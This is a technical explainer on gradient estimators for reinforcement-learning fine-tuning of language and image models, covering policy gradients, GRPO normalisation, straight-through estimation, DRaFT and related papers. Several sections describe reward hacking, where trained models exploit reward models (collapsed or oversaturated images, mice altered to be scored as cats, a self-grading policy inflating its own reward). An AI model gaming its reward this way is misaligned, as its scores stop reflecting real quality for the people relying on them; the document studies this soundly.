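A program can draw an answer by picking a random number $u$ between 0 and 1 and returning A if $u$ is below 0.5, B if it is between 0.5 and 0.8, and C if it is higher. Suppose $u$ is 0.75, which gives B. A tiny change to a logit moves the boundaries slightly, but 0.75 still falls in B's range, so the answer and its score stay the same. The derivative of the score with respect to the logits is zero for almost every $u$, and *Credit Assignment Techniques in Stochastic Computation Graphs* (2019) adopts zero as the convention for any sampling operation. Backpropagating through the draw would therefore give the logits no gradient, whatever the answers' scores.

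The expected score does change, because the answer switches for small ranges of $u$. If C's logit rises by a small amount $\delta$, the boundary between A and B falls by $0.1\delta$ and the boundary between B and C falls by $0.16\delta$. For values of $u$ that the first boundary passes, the answer changes from A to B and the score drops by 1. For those that the second passes, the answer changes from B to C and the score rises by 3. The expected score therefore changes by $-0.1\delta + 0.48\delta = 0.38\delta$, which matches C's entry in the exact gradient. The whole gradient comes from these switches, and the log-derivative identity recovers it by differentiating the probabilities of the answers rather than the answers themselves.

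### Slopes, missing answers and relative scores

The derivative of a loss gives the direction and size of the adjustment to each output. A reward model could supply something similar because it is a neural network, and its score has a derivative with respect to the vectors that represent the answer's tokens. The usual update does not use that derivative. A score of 3 does not show which sentence produced it or what change would have raised it to 4, and training can only find out by comparing many answers. But because the update needs only the score, the score can come from any source, including a person or a compiler.

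Answers that the policy didn't sample contribute nothing directly to the gradient. A batch of four answers misses C 41% of the time ($0.8^4$), even though C is the best answer. If the batch is A, A, B, B, RLOO gives each A an advantage of 2/3 and each B an advantage of −2/3, and the average gradient on the three logits is (1/3, −1/3, 0). C's logit does not move, but after a step of size 1 its probability still falls from 20% to 18%, because A's exponentiated logit rises by more than B's falls. In a real policy, shared weights would also move C's logit up or down, but not because of C's score. Davis and Recht conclude that if neither the base model nor the engineer can produce a good answer, no refinement of the policy gradient will help.

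Because the baseline removes the overall level of the scores, the update also depends only on how they compare within a group. *Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training* (2026) shows that something similar holds on the policy's side. With $s_i$ for the gradient of answer $i$'s log-probability (divided by its length), the group-centred update is proportional to a covariance,

$$\sum_i (r_i - \bar r)(s_i - \bar s),$$

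so any component that all the $s_i$ share cancels. If all four answers open with the same flattering sentence, the update puts no direct pressure on that sentence, even if the reward model strongly dislikes it. One answer in the group has to leave it out first.

### Steps that follow no fixed objective

In ordinary training, each step estimates the gradient of one fixed function. The plain score-function estimator does this too, but common modifications of it do not always. PPO's clipped objective, for example, changes with every batch because its probability ratio is computed relative to the policy that generated that batch.

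An update is the gradient of some function exactly when its cross-derivatives agree, meaning that its A-component changes with B's probability at the same rate as its B-component changes with A's probability. *ODRPO* (2026) uses this condition for group-based updates with several reward levels.

Davis and Recht prove that when rewards are simply right or wrong, GRPO performs gradient ascent on a fixed function of the success probability $p$, even though it divides by the standard deviation. For large groups, this function approaches $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$, whose slope is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. A small improvement on a prompt the policy solves 1% of the time therefore counts about five times as much as the same improvement on one it solves half the time. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) explains that Dr. GRPO performs gradient ascent on $p$ itself. Davis and Recht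 see no reason to prefer any other function to $p$. They add that a policy flexible enough to get every prompt right would maximise all of these functions, so the choice affects the course of training more than the final policy.

That reassurance doesn't extend to learned reward models, whose scores take many values. *GradAlign* (2026) gives a counterexample with three actions and two answers per group, where dividing by the standard deviation leaves only the sign of each score difference. The same happens in the running example with groups of two, where the better answer gets +1 and the worse one −1, whatever the gap. The expected update on the logits is (0.05, −0.21, 0.16), while the exact gradient is (−0.05, −0.33, 0.38). The expected update raises A's probability despite its below-average score, because A beats B more often than it loses to C.

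No function has this update as its gradient, because the update fails the cross-derivative test. Since the probabilities sum to 1, the update can be written as $p_B - 1$ times the change in $p_A$ plus $-1 - p_A$ times the change in $p_B$. The first weight changes at a rate of +1 as $p_B$ rises and the second at −1 as $p_A$ rises. For a gradient, these rates would be equal.

The step above still raises the expected score, but some others don't. *Marginally Correct Tool Caches Can Reverse Group-Normalized Policy Updates* (2026) computes a case whose figures correspond to a safe action that always earns 0.9 and a gamble that earns 1 four times in five and otherwise nothing. The safe action earns more on average, but with groups of 2 to 16 the normalised update favours the gamble, which scores higher in most comparisons. With groups of 32, it favours the safe action. Subtracting the mean without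 dividing favours the safe action at every group size. A policy could learn a similar gamble from a reward model that scores a risky style of answer slightly higher when it works and very low when it fails.

Dividing by answer length can also make an update lower the expected reward. Schwab (2026), in *Ascent Conditions for Length-Normalized Single-Rollout Policy Updates*, considers a policy that fails 10% of the time in 100 steps, succeeds 10% of the time in a single step, and succeeds 80% of the time in 100 steps. The length-normalised update favours the short success so heavily, mostly at the expense of the long one, that failure becomes more likely. In this example, the reversal requires the long answers to be more than about 33 times the length of the short one, which is an extreme spread. In another of Schwab's simulations, the length-normalised run first lost reward, then recovered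 and overtook the unnormalised one.

The problem is older than language-model training. *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* (2019) proves that a common update for discounted rewards is, in general, not the gradient of any function. In preference training, saying that a run maximises the reward model's score therefore assumes something about the normalisation as well as about the reward. If the average score falls early in a run, it is worth trying the plain centred update before concluding that the learning rate is the cause.

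### When the reward contains the policy's own weights

So far the score has been a constant because the reward model is a separate, frozen network. If the reward $R_\theta$ depends on the weights in training, the product rule gives a second term:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[R_\theta(y)] = \mathbb{E}\big[R_\theta(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y) + \nabla_\theta R_\theta(y)\big].$$

The second term is ordinary backpropagation through the reward. *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling* (Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues, 2024) uses both terms. Its model writes out reasoning, then predicts the answer from that reasoning alone, without seeing the question. The reward is the log-probability that the same model gives to the correct answer, minus the log-probability that a frozen copy gives to it using the copy's own reasoning. The first term makes useful reasoning more likely,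 while the second is supervised learning that trains the model to predict the correct answer from the reasoning it sampled.

Average accuracy over five tasks was 66.6% with the second term and 62.0% without it. Most of the gap came from arithmetic, where accuracy was 98% with the term and 81% without it. The average advantage over the other four tasks was only 1.5 points. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the model did better without the term (62.2%) than with it (57.1%).

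*REAL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained language models to grade text on a numerical scale. It computed the reward from the probabilities the model gave to each possible grade, so the reward also depended on the model's parameters. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the correlation with the reference grades was 0.641 under standard reinforcement learning and 0.679 under REAL's method. The paper attributes the gain to combining this reward with the two-term gradient, but its ablation suggests that most of it came from the reward. The correlation was already 0.673 without the second term, and it was 0.667 when that term had the full weight the formula prescribes. The best result used a weight of 0.01.

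A KL penalty in the reward also depends on the policy's weights, but with k1 the second term averages to zero, so programs can leave it out without harm. The term can also be left out deliberately. If a policy graded its own open-ended answers with its live weights, the second term would push it to grade them more generously, and the reward could rise without any change in the answers. Using a frozen judge prevents this. In Viteri and colleagues' method, by contrast, the correct answer is fixed, so a higher reward means a better prediction.

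### Pathwise gradients and continuous outputs

When outputs are continuous, the chain rule can apply all the way from the reward to the policy's parameters. Suppose a policy has one parameter $\theta$ and outputs $x = \theta + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is normally distributed noise with mean 0 and variance 1. The reward is $-(x-3)^2$, so the best output is 3. At $\theta = 0$, the expected reward is −10 and its exact derivative with respect to $\theta$ is 6.

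Once the program has drawn the noise, $x$ is a smooth function of $\theta$, and changing $\theta$ changes $x$ by the same amount, so the pathwise estimate is the slope of the reward at the sampled point, $-2(x-3)$. The score-function estimate is the reward multiplied by the derivative of the log-probability with respect to $\theta$, which here is $x - \theta$.

| Estimate from one sample | Average | Variance | Chance of the wrong sign |
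|---|---|---|---|
| Pathwise | 6 | 4 | 0.1% |
| Score-function, raw reward | 6 | 222 | 50% |
| Score-function, mean reward as baseline | 6 | 82 | 6% |

If the noise is +1, for instance, the output is 1 and the reward is −4. The pathwise estimate is 4, the raw score-function estimate is −4, and the score-function estimate with a baseline is (−4 + 10) × 1 = 6. All three estimates have the same average because integration by parts moves the derivative from the noise's density onto the reward. But the score-function method with a baseline needs about 20 samples to match the precision of one pathwise sample, and even the best constant baseline, −12, only lowers the variance to 78.

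Outputs that don't affect the reward make the difference larger. If the policy has a second output with its own noise, and the reward ignores it, the pathwise estimate for that output is exactly zero, while the score-function estimate is zero only on average and has a variance of 38 even with the baseline. Many tokens in a long answer are like that second output. Schulman and colleagues note that the variance of the score-function estimate often grows in proportion to the number of sampled dimensions.

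The pathwise estimate also has a weakness: it handles rough rewards poorly. Adding a ripple of $0.1\sin(200x)$ changes the reward by at most 0.1 but its slope by up to 20. The pathwise variance rises from 4 to about 204, while the score-function variance stays at 82. If the reward is instead a step, 1 when $x$ exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, the pathwise estimate is zero for every sample, although the true derivative is 0.004. The score-function estimate is still right on average. Mohamed, Rosca and colleagues (2019), in *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning*, compared the estimators on several families of functions and found no ranking that held for all of them. They point out that when the function itself is learned, the better estimator can change during training.

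### The value-gradient hypothesis

Asadulaev, Ognev and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs*, argue that training on text is closer to the pathwise case than it appears. They ask why methods without a value model, such as GRPO, work so well on long answers, and propose that the backward pass already carries something like a value gradient, the derivative of the expected future reward with respect to the model's internal state.

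The argument starts from an idealised policy with continuous outputs and additive noise, whose reward and internal states all change smoothly. Under these assumptions, the score-function update equals a pathwise update on average, as in the example above, and the signal that backpropagation carries from step to step is an unbiased sample of the value gradient. Real tokens violate these assumptions because they are discrete, so noise can't shift the output partway from one word to another. A program can sample a token by adding random noise to every logit and taking the largest, but taking the largest is a step function. The derivation also multiplies each term by both the advantage and the reward, whereas GRPO uses only the advantage.

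The claim is weaker for real transformers. A transformer computes internal states at each token's position, and its attention layers let later positions read the states at earlier ones. Backpropagation from the log-probability of token 50 therefore reaches the computations at position 10, and the update adjusts them partly to make token 50 more likely. The paper's equations get the signal's route slightly wrong. They pass it between final-layer states, but each attention layer reads the layer below, so no later position reads a final-layer state and the signal has to travel through the lower layers. Attention is also less special than Asadulaev and colleagues suggest. They write that a recurrent network can pass credit only through its sampled tokens, but in their own formula its hidden state also feeds directly into the next one.

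The gradient that flows back through attention is the derivative of the log-probabilities of tokens the policy has already written, multiplied by constants. It does not include the derivative of the reward. Supervised fine-tuning on the same answer would backpropagate the same derivatives along the same paths, with every constant equal to 1.

Asadulaev and colleagues acknowledge that one path is missing, the one from an internal state through the sampled token to the next state. They bound the error at each position by

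$$C\sqrt{H_t / \log |V|},$$

where $H_t$ is the policy's entropy at that position (its uncertainty about the next token, in nats), $|V|$ is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, and $C$ is a constant that depends on the network. With 100,000 tokens in the vocabulary, the bound is $0.29C$ at an entropy of 1 nat and $0.029C$ at 0.01 nats. They argue that the gap is usually small, because pretrained models are nearly certain about most tokens.

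The bound is loosest at tokens where the model is uncertain, though, and these tokens matter most. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) attributes most of the gains in reasoning to them. Where the policy is almost certain, the missing path is small, but training also has little to change. The errors also accumulate over later positions, each multiplied by how strongly the network passes signals along. A factor of 1.01 per token grows to about 21,000 over 1,000 tokens, while 0.99 shrinks to about 0.00004, so for long answers the bound could be almost any size.

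The experiments don't settle this. They used 20 pretraining checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B, a small open model, on a task where the model copies one of four labels from the prompt. The reward was the probability of the correct label, so it was differentiable and depended directly on the policy's weights. The method's score for each checkpoint had a rank correlation of about 0.60 with the improvement from 10 to 30 GRPO updates. That may be useful for choosing a checkpoint, but Asadulaev and colleagues call the setup partly toy-like. The answers were one token long, so the experiments didn't test a long chain of sampled tokens, and they used no learned reward model.

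The path is missing only by comparison with the idealised model. Schulman and colleagues' theorem covers discrete sampling, and their estimator accounts for a token's effect on everything after it by multiplying the token's log-probability gradient by the later rewards. The policy gradient is correct on average at any entropy, but it is less precise than it would be with a usable slope.

### Whether the estimator changes the model

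People disagree about whether two estimators that have the same average and differ only in noise could produce models that behave differently. The argument against is that, with a KL penalty, each training prompt has exactly one best distribution over answers, so any two methods that reach it produce the same behaviour on those prompts. Anyone who expects one method to give a safer or more honest model then has to claim that the optimiser tends to find better-behaved weights among the many that fit equally well.

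That claim could be true. Real runs stop well short of the optimum, and noisier gradients can take them along different paths. Different weights can also give the same answers on the training prompts but different answers on other prompts. These points show only that a difference is possible, not which estimator would perform better.

Part of the disagreement is about the training objective. Developers can backpropagate through all of a model's reasoning if it consists of continuous vectors, so they can train the model directly on example answers, without a reward model that the policy might exploit. If that model behaves better, the reason may be the absence of a reward model rather than the gradient estimator.

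*Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025) offers some indirect evidence that very different ways of estimating a gradient can reach similar accuracy. Evolution strategies add random noise to the model's weights, score each altered copy, and move the weights toward the copies that scored well, without backpropagation. On maths benchmarks, the resulting models were competitive with models trained by PPO, GRPO and Dr. GRPO. The comparison isn't a clean test, because evolution strategies maximise a slightly different objective, the score averaged over nearby weights. Models with similar accuracy on maths could also differ greatly in other behaviour.

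A cleaner experiment would start from one checkpoint and one reward model, train with two unbiased estimators until the score and the KL divergence match, and compare the resulting models on unfamiliar prompts. It would need several runs with each estimator, because runs that differ only in random seed will also produce different models.

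## Sending gradients through the reward model itself

In image generation, the chain rule can usually give the gradient of the score with respect to the policy's weights, because the outputs are continuous and most image reward models are differentiable. Methods that backpropagate a reward gradient through text have to replace the true derivative with an approximation.

*Understanding Reinforcement Learning-Based Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models* (Uehara, Zhao et al., 2024) compares this approach with PPO. Backpropagating through the reward model trains much faster and is easy to implement if a differentiable reward model already exists, but it needs more memory. PPO also works when the score comes from a black box such as a physics simulation. To backpropagate in that case, developers must first train a differentiable substitute, and its errors affect the fine-tuning even though an accurate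 score was available.

### Backpropagating through an image generator

A diffusion model starts from random noise and uses the same network to remove some of it at each of, say, 50 steps. In DDIM, a common sampling procedure, only the starting noise is random. For a fixed starting noise, the finished image is a smooth function of the network's weights, just as $x = \theta + \varepsilon$ was in the one-parameter example. Backpropagation can therefore go from the score to the pixels and back through every denoising step, adding each step's contribution to the weights' gradient.

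Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023), in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, did this with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and called the method DRaFT. A backward pass through 50 steps needs the internal activations of 50 runs of the network. To fit this in memory, they stored only the input to each step and recomputed the rest when needed. They also froze the original network and trained a small set of added weights, called LoRA weights.

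A variant, DRaFT-K, treats the partly denoised image $K$ steps before the end as a constant and backpropagates only through the last $K$ steps. This gradient is biased because it leaves out how the weights affected the earlier steps, but it still worked much better than the full gradient. The scores below come from the same reward model used for training, HPSv2, which was trained on people's choices between images.

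| Steps in the backward pass | HPSv2 score after training |
|---|---|
| Original model, no training | 0.270 |
| 50 (all) | 0.303 |
| 30 | 0.312 |
| 10 | 0.343 |
| 5 | 0.350 |
| 1 | 0.347 |

The likely cause is exploding gradients. A long chain multiplies many derivatives together, and Clark and colleagues found that the gradient grew with $K$. Clipping the gradient to a very small size helped the 50-step version substantially but made almost no difference to the one-step version. Every step uses the same weights, so training through only the last step still changed the whole process. The images didn't change much unless the new weights were used for at least 10 to 20 of the 50 steps.

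When the reward was a predictor that rates an image's attractiveness from 1 to 10, DRaFT raised the score more than 200 times faster than DDPO, a policy-gradient reinforcement learning method for diffusion models. The images improved at first, but with more training they all looked nearly the same. A model rewarded for images that compress badly drew an octopus with more than eight arms after too much training, and models trained on human preferences added fine detail even when the prompt asked for a simple drawing.

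### Two explanations of the collapse

Clark and colleagues attribute the collapse to deficient rewards, and suggest that a fast optimiser is useful partly because it exposes the deficiencies. Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024), in *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, argue instead that the objective itself is at fault. They prove this by showing that the average score over a mixture of images can't exceed the score of the best image, so a model that maximises only the expected score ends up giving all its probability to that image. A better reward model would not prevent this, because it would still score one image at a time, without measuring variety across images.

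The proof also explains why an earlier fix failed. Clark and colleagues randomly switched off parts of the aesthetic predictor during training, at rates as high as 95%, but the images still collapsed. Jena and colleagues point out that this only defines a new reward function, which has its own best image.

The two explanations fit different symptoms. Maximising the expected score leads to a single image per prompt. That image might be excellent, so maximisation alone doesn't explain extra arms, or images that look alike across different prompts. The aesthetic predictor doesn't take the prompt as input, so the same image would score best for all 45 animal names in Clark and colleagues' experiment, which is a defect of the reward. The proof applies equally to policy gradients, because it concerns the optimum and not how training reaches it. With a KL penalty, the optimum is the reference distribution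 reweighted by $e^{r/\beta}$, rather than a single image.

A KL penalty has practical drawbacks, though. Jena and colleagues had to fix its coefficient before each run, and a run took 32 GPU-hours on H100 chips. The larger model, SDXL, made good images at a coefficient of 10, but Stable Diffusion 1.4 broke down at that value and did best at 0.1. Clark and colleagues had more success with a method that takes less compute. After training, they multiplied the LoRA weights by a number below 1, which moves the model part of the way back to the original. They tested this by training on HPSv2 and scoring the images with a second reward model, PickScore.

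Jena and colleagues object that both remedies treat every denoising step alike. Because early steps determine what kind of image will appear and later ones fill in detail, Jena and colleagues argue for staying closer to the original model early on. Their method shifts from the original model to the fine-tuned one during image generation. *Explore or Converge?* (2026) goes further and argues that the root cause of reward hacking is using one reward signal for all stages of denoising. That can't be the whole cause, since Clark and colleagues' models lost diversity and realism even when the gradient passed through only the last step.

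### Image models exploit scores without gradients too

Newer work shows that image models can exploit a score even when training never differentiates it. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with GRPO on two automatic scores: how accurately the image rendered requested text, and GenEval, which checks such things as the number, position and attributes of objects. It then scored the images with HPSv3, a human-preference model not used in training, and measured how much images for the same prompt differed.

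| Training | Trained score | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | text 0.58, GenEval 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.8 |
| Text, GRPO without a KL penalty | 0.93 | 8.11 | 18.2 |
| Text, KL penalty on every image | 0.86 | 9.89 | 21.3 |
| Text, GARDO | 0.92 | 9.75 | 21.6 |
| GenEval, GRPO without a KL penalty | 0.95 | 6.73 | 15.6 |
| GenEval, KL penalty on every image | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.7 |
| GenEval, GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 25.0 |

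Without a penalty, the trained score rose while the preference score and diversity fell. A penalty on every image prevented that but slowed learning. GARDO applies a stronger penalty to only about a tenth of the images, choosing those that rank much higher in their batch by the trained score than by two other reward models. It also periodically resets the reference model and gives extra weight to high-scoring images that differ from the rest of their group.

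In both tasks, GARDO achieved nearly all of the gain from training without a penalty. Its HPSv3 score dropped little or not at all on the text task, but on GenEval it was 9.27, still below the untrained model's 9.70. The paper also includes the two helper models among its "unseen" metrics, but GARDO's results on those are weaker evidence because the same models helped decide which images to penalise.

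Both of those training scores are rule-based, but the same thing happens with a learned preference model. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) reports a GRPO run on HPSv2 in which the score kept climbing while image quality collapsed around step 160, with heavily oversaturated colours. The paper attributes this to GRPO's division by the standard deviation and proposes rewarding each image for how often it wins pairwise comparisons within its group. But division can't be the whole cause, because when He and colleagues removed it from their unpenalised runs, HPSv3 recovered only from 8.11 to 8.32 on text and from 6.73 to 6.91 on GenEval.

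### Making a token differentiable

For text, the program has to get a derivative past the step where it picks a token. If the three answers from before are single tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, their logits can be the logarithms of these, −0.69, −1.20 and −1.61. For each token, the program draws $u$ uniformly between 0 and 1, computes $g = -\log(-\log u)$, which follows the Gumbel distribution, and adds $g$ to the logit. It then picks the token with the largest sum, which samples each token with exactly its softmax probability. If the values of $g$ are 0.2, 1.0 and 0.3, the sums are −0.49, −0.20 and −1.31, and the program picks B.

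Picking the largest is a step function, so Gumbel-softmax replaces it with a softmax of the sums divided by a temperature $\tau$:

$$w_i = \frac{e^{(\ell_i + g_i)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{(\ell_j + g_j)/\tau}}.$$

At $\tau = 1$ the weights are 0.36 for A, 0.48 for B and 0.16 for C. At $\tau = 0.1$ they are 0.05, 0.95 and nearly 0. Each weight is a smooth function of the logits. A language model turns each token into a vector called an embedding, so the program can feed the reward model the weighted average of the three embeddings. Every operation from the logits to the score is then differentiable.

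The averaging creates two problems. The reward model's embedding table needs an entry for every token the policy can produce, so in practice the two models should share a vocabulary. The reward model also has to score a blend of tokens, which it was not trained on. A lower temperature makes the blend more like a real token, but it also makes the function closer to a step again, with slopes that are close to zero almost everywhere and very steep at the boundaries.

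The straight-through trick avoids scoring a blend. On the forward pass, the reward model receives B, the token the program picked. On the backward pass, the program takes the slope of the score at B's embedding and carries it back as if the input had been the blend. In code, the input is $y_{\text{hard}} - \mathrm{sg}(y_{\text{soft}}) + y_{\text{soft}}$, where $\mathrm{sg}$ marks a value that the backward pass treats as constant. The two soft terms cancel on the forward pass, and only the last one has a derivative on the backward pass.

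This makes the score valid but leaves the gradient estimate biased. *Categorical Reparameterization with Denoising Diffusion models* (Gourevitch, Durmus and colleagues, 2026) explains that the bias arises because the true gradient depends only on the scores of real tokens, while these estimators also depend on how the score behaves between them. Two reward functions that agree on every real token can therefore give different gradient estimates.

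The three tokens show how badly this can go. Consider two reward functions of the weights,

$$f_1 = w_A + 3w_C, \qquad f_2 = w_A + 3w_C - 8\,w_A w_C.$$

For a real token, one weight is 1 and the others are 0, so the product is 0 and both functions give the three tokens rewards of 1, 0 and 3. The exact gradient on the logits is therefore (−0.05, −0.33, 0.38) in both cases. The simplest straight-through estimator, which uses the policy's ordinary probabilities as the blend, gives this gradient on average for $f_1$ because $f_1$ is linear. For $f_2$ it gives (−0.05, 0.15, −0.10), so training would make the second token, which has the lowest reward, more likely and the third, which has the highest, less likely.

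ReinMax, a refinement of straight-through estimation, gives the exact gradient for quadratic functions such as $f_2$, but it has no such guarantee for a reward model, which is a deep network. Comparisons between real answers don't determine the reward model slopes that straight-through estimation relies on.

### GRADE: one test on film reviews

*GRADE* (Nel, 2026) tested both techniques on Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter language model. The task was to continue the opening of an IMDB film review in a positive tone, in at most 64 tokens. The reward model was another copy of Qwen3-4B with a small classifier on top, trained on 5,000 labelled reviews. Each method ran for 250 training steps with the same learning rate.

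| Method | Test score | Reported gradient variance |
|---|---|---|
| Gumbel-softmax with straight-through | 0.763 | 0.003 |
| REINFORCE | 0.617 | 0.050 |
| Gumbel-softmax alone | 0.590 | 68.44 |
| PPO | 0.510 | Not given |

Nel presents this as a 50% improvement over PPO and credits the steadier gradients. The text also calls the variance figures standard deviations. If they are, the gap in variance is much wider. Either way, the figures are weak evidence of which estimator is more accurate, because an estimator can have low variance just by having small gradients, and straight-through gradients are biased. The paper sketches a proof that the Gumbel-softmax gradient never varies more than the policy gradient, under mild conditions on the reward. Its own result for Gumbel-softmax alone, 68.44, contradicts this.

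With that method, the reward model's scores for blends stayed near 0.35 during training, but it scored the finished policy's real text at 0.590. The temperature was scheduled to fall from 2.0 to 0.5 over 2,000 steps, but the run lasted only 250 steps and reached about 1.82, so the blends stayed far from real tokens throughout.

The comparison with policy gradients favours the straight-through method less than it appears to. The straight-through policy drifted 10 to 12 nats from the reference model, while REINFORCE stayed close to zero. The stated objective subtracts 0.1 times the KL divergence from the score. If the plotted divergence is the one in that objective, the straight-through policy reached an objective value of at most about −0.24, and REINFORCE about 0.62. REINFORCE's small drift suggests that the shared learning rate was too low for it. The results table gives no score for the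 untrained model. The significance tests compare training steps within runs, so they don't show how much the results would vary between repeated runs.

The larger problem is that the test scores came from the same reward model that the policy was trained to maximise. The 25,000 test reviews were new, so the result shows that the policy learned to raise this score on unfamiliar prompts, but not that a human reader would find the continuations more positive, or even readable. A policy that just repeated "wonderful" might score as well. A second sentiment classifier, a fluency check and a few hundred human judgements would have shown whether the continuations were in fact more positive and readable.

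Sentiment is also probably an easy case for straight-through estimation. Each positive word tends to raise the score more or less independently, so the reward is closer to linear than one that judges whether an argument is sound. Training time also limits the method on longer answers, because the backward pass has to cross every generated token. The 250 steps took about two hours with straight-through and one hour with REINFORCE. Gradients can also explode over long chains, as DRaFT's did over 50 denoising steps, and reasoning models write thousands of tokens.

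### Steering a diffusion language model

Some language models generate text by diffusion, starting with every position masked and filling in a few at each pass, in no fixed order. *Entropy Aware Reward Guidance for Diffusion Language Model Alignment* (Tejaswi, Rout and colleagues, 2026) uses reward gradients to steer such a model during generation without changing its weights. At each pass, the paper's method, EntRGi, takes a few gradient steps on the logits of the masked positions to raise the reward model's score, then samples the next tokens.

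Feeding the reward model an average embedding moves its input away from real tokens, while feeding it a sampled token creates a mismatch between the input and the gradient. Both errors grow as the language model becomes less certain. EntRGi mixes the two inputs and weights the sampled token by the position's entropy divided by its maximum, which is about 11 nats, so at 5.5 nats the input is half sampled token and half average. Where the language model is confident, the input is mostly the average, which does little harm because it is already close to a real token.

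On prompts from RewardBench 2, the best of four answers from Dream, a 7-billion-parameter model, scored 2.99 on average without guidance and 3.91 with EntRGi. Scores from a much larger outside judge rose only from 4.15 to 4.25. Using the average embedding throughout did about as well, at 3.95 and 4.22, although EntRGi had a small lead on two other sets of prompts. Both measures generally improved with three or four gradient steps per pass, but the judge's scores collapsed beyond four.

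Tejaswi and colleagues also turned this into a training method. The model writes answers under guidance, and training then raises the log-probability of those answers. The reward's derivative helps choose the text, but the weight update is ordinary supervised learning. On one set of prompts, the average score was 0.90 higher than with a GRPO-style method after the same number of steps. However, it converged faster in wall-clock time in only one of four settings. As with GRADE, the same reward model guided the training and scored the answers.

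Their work also relaxes the requirement that the language model and reward model share a vocabulary. One model they tested shared only about half its tokens with the reward models. They gave the missing tokens a zero embedding, so those tokens received no gradient. Guidance still helped, but the training gains on that model were smaller, at most 0.52.

### Using a judge's gradient only to divide the credit

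*Grad2Reward* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) differentiates a reward model but still updates the policy in the usual way. The reward model is a frozen copy of the starting policy, which answers true or false to questions such as whether a reply meets a given medical criterion. One backward pass through this judge computes the gradient of the verdict's log-probability with respect to each token's embedding. The dot product of the gradient and the embedding estimates how much the token contributed to the verdict, and a softmax turns these estimates into shares that sum to 1. Each token receives its share of the reward, and a token-level version of GRPO uses these rewards to update the policy.

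The judge's gradient therefore never reaches the policy. It is used only to compute weights for the log-probabilities of tokens the policy has already sampled. No relaxation is needed, and the judge always reads real text.

The method can still bias the update, because each token's return counts only its own share of the reward and the shares of later tokens. Leaving out earlier shares is harmless when they were fixed before the policy chose the token, but here the judge divides the reward after processing the whole answer, so a token can change the shares of earlier ones. Suppose a pass earns 1 more than a fail, the second of two tokens decides whether the answer passes, and the judge's gradient gives that token a tenth of the reward. Its return differs by only 0.1 between a pass and a fail, although it caused the whole difference of 1.

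On ResearchQA, a set of academic questions, Llama-3.1-8B scored 68.9 with this method, compared with 65.9 with ordinary GRPO and 67.0 with a stronger baseline. A larger model that was not part of the training loop graded the answers, using different prompts, so these gains are better evidence of quality than GRADE's.

### Does following the slope exploit the score more?

The reward model's gradient can find a coordinated change to an image that raises the score but is almost invisible, and that random variation would almost never produce. A 512 by 512 colour image consists of 786,432 numbers. Suppose the score has a slope of 0.0001, up or down, with respect to each. Moving every number by 0.01 in the direction that raises the score adds about 0.79, while moving each by 0.01 in a random direction typically changes the score by about 0.0009, nearly 900 times less. The comparisons don't train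 the reward model to have sensible slopes in such coordinated directions, because its training images seldom differ only in that way.

A diffusion model can't follow this recipe exactly because it can't set each pixel freely, but it can get close. Clark and colleagues used DRaFT to train Stable Diffusion until an image classifier labelled its pictures of mice as cats. The animals mostly kept their shape but gained cat-like textures, which were enough to fool that classifier. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) tries to remove such steep local slopes. It takes gradients from a version of the reward model that is less sensitive to small changes in the image and in the reward model's own weights, and finds that reducing both sensitivities together reduces exploitation most.

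However, both methods optimize the same expected score, and in the GRPO runs, sampling alone quickly led to oversaturated and distorted images. A policy gradient can only reinforce exploits that the policy sometimes produces by chance, but repeated training changes the policy and therefore what it might produce.

No published experiment seems to have directly compared exploitation under reward gradients with exploitation under reinforcement learning. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports another team's hypothesis that methods with access to reward gradients are more vulnerable, but its own experiments find exploitation across many rewards under reinforcement learning. Clark and colleagues compared how fast the two methods raised a score. Nel used the same model and reward for both methods but had no independent judge.

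Existing impressions of which method exploits the reward model more are hard to interpret because the methods differ in speed. If one method raises the score 200 times faster, it will also reach the bad images sooner. After an equal number of steps, it will look more prone to exploitation even if both methods would have produced the same images at the same score. Whichever side is right, a team that switches from policy gradients to backpropagation and still inspects a checkpoint only every few hundred steps may miss the whole period between the first improvement and the collapse.

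## How the update differs from training on example answers or preference pairs

Developers can also fine-tune a policy without scoring any new answers. Supervised fine-tuning uses example answers, and DPO (direct preference optimisation) uses a fixed set of pairs in which a judge preferred one answer to the other. Like the usual reward-model update, both methods raise or lower the log-probability of particular answers. For one prompt, the three steps are proportional to

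$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Supervised fine-tuning:}\quad & \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{\text{given}})\\
\text{Reward model:}\quad & \tfrac{1}{G}\textstyle\sum_{i} A_i\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i)\\
\text{DPO:}\quad & \beta\, w\, \big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l)\big]
\end{aligned}$$

where $A_i$ is the advantage of the policy's own answer $y_i$, $y_w$ and $y_l$ are the preferred and rejected answers, and $w$ is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks as the policy learns the pair.

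| | Supervised fine-tuning | Reward-model update | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the answers | People or another model, in advance | The policy, during training | Usually an earlier model, in advance |
| Weight on an answer | 1 | Its advantage, positive or negative | Positive if preferred, equally negative if rejected |
| Answers pushed down | None directly | Those scoring below the baseline | The rejected one |
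| When the push fades | When the policy is nearly certain of the answer | When the sampled answers score alike | When the policy favours the preferred answer much more than the reference model does |
| Differentiable from loss to weights | Yes | Only from the log-probabilities; not through the sampling or the score | Yes |

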